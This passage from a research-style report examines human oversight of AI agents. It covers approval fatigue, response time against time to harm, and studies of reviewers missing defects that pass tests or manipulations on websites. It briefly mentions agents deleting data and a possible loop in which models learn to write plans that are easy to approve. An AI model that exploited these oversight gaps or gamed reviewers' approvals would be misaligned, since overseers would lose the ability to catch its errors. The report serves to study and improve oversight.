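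More prompts can therefore leave an agent less well supervised. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then misses more and more. When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how large it is for real people.

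Some other records are harder to make look better without improving oversight. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they catch planted errors. Waiting times would reveal the problem with the refund queue, and review times would reveal a reviewer who clicks through requests. None of these records would help with the overnight agent, which sends no requests.

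### Putting the metrics together

Only comparing response time with time to harm can show that a person can't stop a particular harmful action in time. If the payment goes out two minutes after the warning and the user needs three hours to respond, the user can't stop it, however favourable the other metrics are. A high action rate shows only that a person can't judge every action. The sandbox agent acts too fast for its user to do that, but the user doesn't need to.

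Reading load can sometimes rule out a rescue without a user study. A person has to read the essential evidence before responding, so if reading it takes longer than the time to harm, they will be too late. For a refund request, reading takes 38 seconds, well under the five minutes available, so a rescue is possible, though this doesn't show that it will succeed.

The size of the workload depends on two numbers together. The rate of consequential actions gives the number of decisions, provided that each one goes to a person, and reading load gives part of the time for each:

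*share of time busy* = *decisions per minute* × *minutes per decision*

For the refund reviewer this is 0.4 decisions a minute × 2 minutes each, or 80%. Both numbers are needed, because a reviewer could easily handle 0.4 one-minute decisions a minute but not 0.4 three-minute ones. The workload then determines the wait, which is part of the response time.

If a person looks only at checkpoints, the response time should also include the interval between them, because the person may notice a problem a whole interval late.

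Together, the metrics also show which change would help. Suppose the company wants the reviewer to answer at least 90% of refund requests before the software pays. With a five-minute timeout, one reviewer can serve only one agent, answering about 90% of requests in time while being busy 8% of the time. With a 20-minute timeout, the same reviewer can serve nine agents, but customers may wait up to 15 minutes longer for their money.

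## Whether people with enough time notice and stop errors

Suppose a reviewer answers 90% of refund requests before the software pays them. If the reviewer recognises only four in ten of the bad ones, about 36% of the bad refunds get stopped. In general:

*chance of stopping an error* = *chance of responding in time* × *chance of catching the error, given enough time*

All the metrics so far relate to the first factor. Researchers can measure the second by letting people check for as long as they like.

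### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent to write six short functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the code passed some automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

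The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt, and each person got two tasks of each kind:

- No defect: the code was correct and passed the checks.
- Silent defect: the code broke a less obvious requirement but still passed.
- Blatant defect: the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants easily found the obvious defects, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because they couldn't continue until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The agent wasn't getting further ahead while they checked, so its speed can't explain why they didn't fix the other 61%.

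To see what went wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

People's sense of how well they had overseen the work was a poor guide to whether they caught the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

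Behavioural oversight was common but often missed the point:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.)

Generic checking was the largest source of missed errors. In one task, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but misread that output, much as Grigorev read `terraform destroy` and took it for a clean-up.

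People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Extra time may have helped, but some of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. People also went without typing for a larger share of the time on the tasks they got right (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by how much they clicked and typed could therefore reward those who do worse.

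The 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done.

A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a blatant one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11, but that group had only six people. The tasks were also much shorter than real development work, and everyone was reviewing finished code, whereas someone overseeing a running agent would have to check code that was still changing.

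### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to live supervision in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight. The participants didn't know the study was about manipulation.

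They watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

Supervised tasks went better overall. People avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the 16 patterns, equally often on four and less often on two. (Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14, but their own table has four ties at 100%.)

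This comparison is with people working alone, so some of the gain may belong to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The averages below, calculated from the published rates, separate the two groups:

| Share of manipulations avoided | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 patterns that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
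| 5 patterns where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 patterns | 72% | 85% |

The supervisor's judgement mattered most for the five patterns that Operator had not handled by itself, and nearly half of those manipulations still succeeded. The worst result came from a site that misled people into thinking they had to register. Only 25% of participants avoided the trick while supervising, compared with 40% working alone. Some participants considered registration normal.

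Supervisors also tended to look only where the agent was looking. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Eight described switching between its written plan and the live screen, and often missing actions while they switched.

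In many of the successful interventions, people stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, rather than because they had spotted the trick. This is encouraging for live intervention, because stopping on suspicion is much faster than working out what's wrong. But every website in the study was manipulative, so the results can't show how often such cautious supervisors would interrupt an agent that was working properly.

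Each percentage for a single pattern came from about 11 people, so one person's choice changed it by about nine percentage points. Participants could also pause the recordings, so nobody had to keep up with the agent.

### What developers watch in practice

People in an experiment know the researchers expect them to pay attention. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents in real time. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it.

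The developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or too many turns in a conversation. These signs are easy to monitor, but they appear late. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a developer watching for long runs would have had no warning. One developer also found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, so it was easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

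Developers put more effort into reviewing finished work, but they still used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. Relying on passing tests can miss errors, as every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the checks.

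Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this made live monitoring seem unnecessary. By contrast, most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed said they often watched their agents, so habits may differ a good deal between workplaces.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means approving requests with less and less thought as they pile up. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people refused the commands less often as the session went on. This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, because the right answer to a planted command was always to refuse. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

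A shorter experiment found no such decline. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

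| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time per prompt | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people with the most prompts spent the least time on each and still blocked the most. Their lead over the second group is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that eight extra harmless prompts made them careless. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the mistakes had no real consequences.

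The third group's result is harder to explain. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so Yan found the same gap between perceived and effective oversight as Dissanayake and colleagues did.

Code review provides evidence over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents on GitHub over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

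Reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation because comments fell as approvals rose, but better code would also attract fewer comments. They had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient about everything.

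Fatigue can also lead people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how risky auto-approval is, but they do show that many of the people harmed were not being asked to review the agent's actions.

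In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but the script could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show just the raw command on a single line. Someone who approves quickly may therefore be tired, or may have read the whole prompt without finding enough information to judge the command.

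None of these studies varied how many requests arrived per minute, and 50 prompts in ten minutes might affect people quite differently from 50 spread over a day. Simulations can't replace such a study. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies, and their ranking changed with the assumed level of fatigue.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem grows with use. When agents do the work, people get less practice at it and lose some of the skill they need to judge it. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared to take over when they most need to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

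Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that sound fluent and confident. If developers train new models on those approvals, the models may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely.

Decades of research on automation support the first part of the argument, but the feedback loop is mostly a plausible warning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who had used agents more were no worse at fixing silent defects, which is slight evidence against a rapid decline. But a comparison between 36 people can't show how years of use would affect any one of them.

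One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They partly agree that better displays will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can encourage misplaced trust and that no display prevents exhaustion after a long shift.

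They propose measuring the quality of oversight directly, with four kinds of record:

- Review time: whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or fail to slow down for complicated cases.
- Overrides: whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire.
- Evidence-seeking: whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- Planted errors: whether people catch known mistakes that someone has inserted into the agent's work.

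The first three measure behavioural oversight, which can look healthy while defects get through. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people did extra checking in 92% of the silent-defect tasks. Planted errors come much closer to measuring effective oversight, but a reliable estimate takes a lot of them. If the true catch rate is about 50%, estimating it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 planted errors:

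*number needed* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

If one in every 20 requests contained a planted error, the test would take 80 hours, or two working weeks, for the earlier refund reviewer, who sees 24 requests an hour. The company could pool results from several reviewers to get an answer sooner, but it would learn less about each reviewer. It would also need software that blocks a planted action if the reviewer approves it.

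The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A company that planted only errors like the easiest one in *Looks Fine to Me* would conclude that its reviewers catch three-quarters of mistakes, or almost none if it used only errors like the hardest. Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of reviewers' work are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks review time can leave each request open for a minute before clicking "approve".

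### The case that experienced users watch selectively

A more optimistic reading is that people who check less are choosing better moments to check. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one than beginners but interrupt more often. They may have learned which work they can leave unchecked and which warning signs to take seriously.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, and objected most to destructive actions and access to sensitive data. Trust and time pressure also affected how closely they looked, though a tight deadline doesn't make an action any safer. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

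Participants in Yan's experiment were also selective. Among those who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which would do little harm. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Still, 35% let it permanently delete the timesheet.

The interruption rate doesn't measure how reliably people notice and stop errors, because it leaves out the errors they miss. Suppose a beginner's agent makes 10 serious errors in 100 turns and the beginner interrupts five of them. An experienced user gives the agent harder work, so it makes 20 serious errors in 100 turns, and the user interrupts nine. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the share of errors caught has fallen from 50% to 45%. If the agent had made 12 errors instead of 20, the same nine interruptions would have raised the share to 75%.

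Selective watching also depends on signs that an action needs checking. It should work reasonably well when an agent announces a deletion or opens a file of passwords, because an experienced user knows to check those actions, but flawed code that passes every test gives no such sign.

### The missing experiment on speed

No published study appears to have varied an agent's speed, reading load or checkpoint interval and then counted how often people stopped it before it did harm, though several have done part of this.

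*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 participants supervised a simulated agent on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, sometimes with checkpoints along the way and sometimes with only one at the end. The intermediate checkpoints were placed where a mathematical model predicted they would save the most time. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with them and 265 seconds without, and 81% of participants preferred having them.

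The benefit of the extra checkpoints depended on when the agent went wrong. They cut total time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Each check was 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to go over. Zhou and colleagues measured the time taken to complete the task correctly, but did not report what share of errors people caught. The agent could redo any faulty step, so catching an error late added time but caused no lasting damage.

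The experiments with Magentic-UI showed reviewers the agent's record in different ways and counted the errors they caught, but the agent had already finished. Yan's experiment varied the number of prompts and counted blocked actions, but the assistant waited for every answer.

The missing experiment would give people the same planted errors from a fast agent and a slow one. Each error would cause harm at a set time unless someone stopped it. Researchers on automated driving already do something similar when they give drivers five or seven seconds to take over. Reliably telling whether people stop 50% of errors or 40% would take roughly 390 errors at each speed. That is about 39 people with ten errors each, and somewhat more because one person's results tend to be similar. By comparison, the last Magentic-UI study had 24 wrong answers per display.
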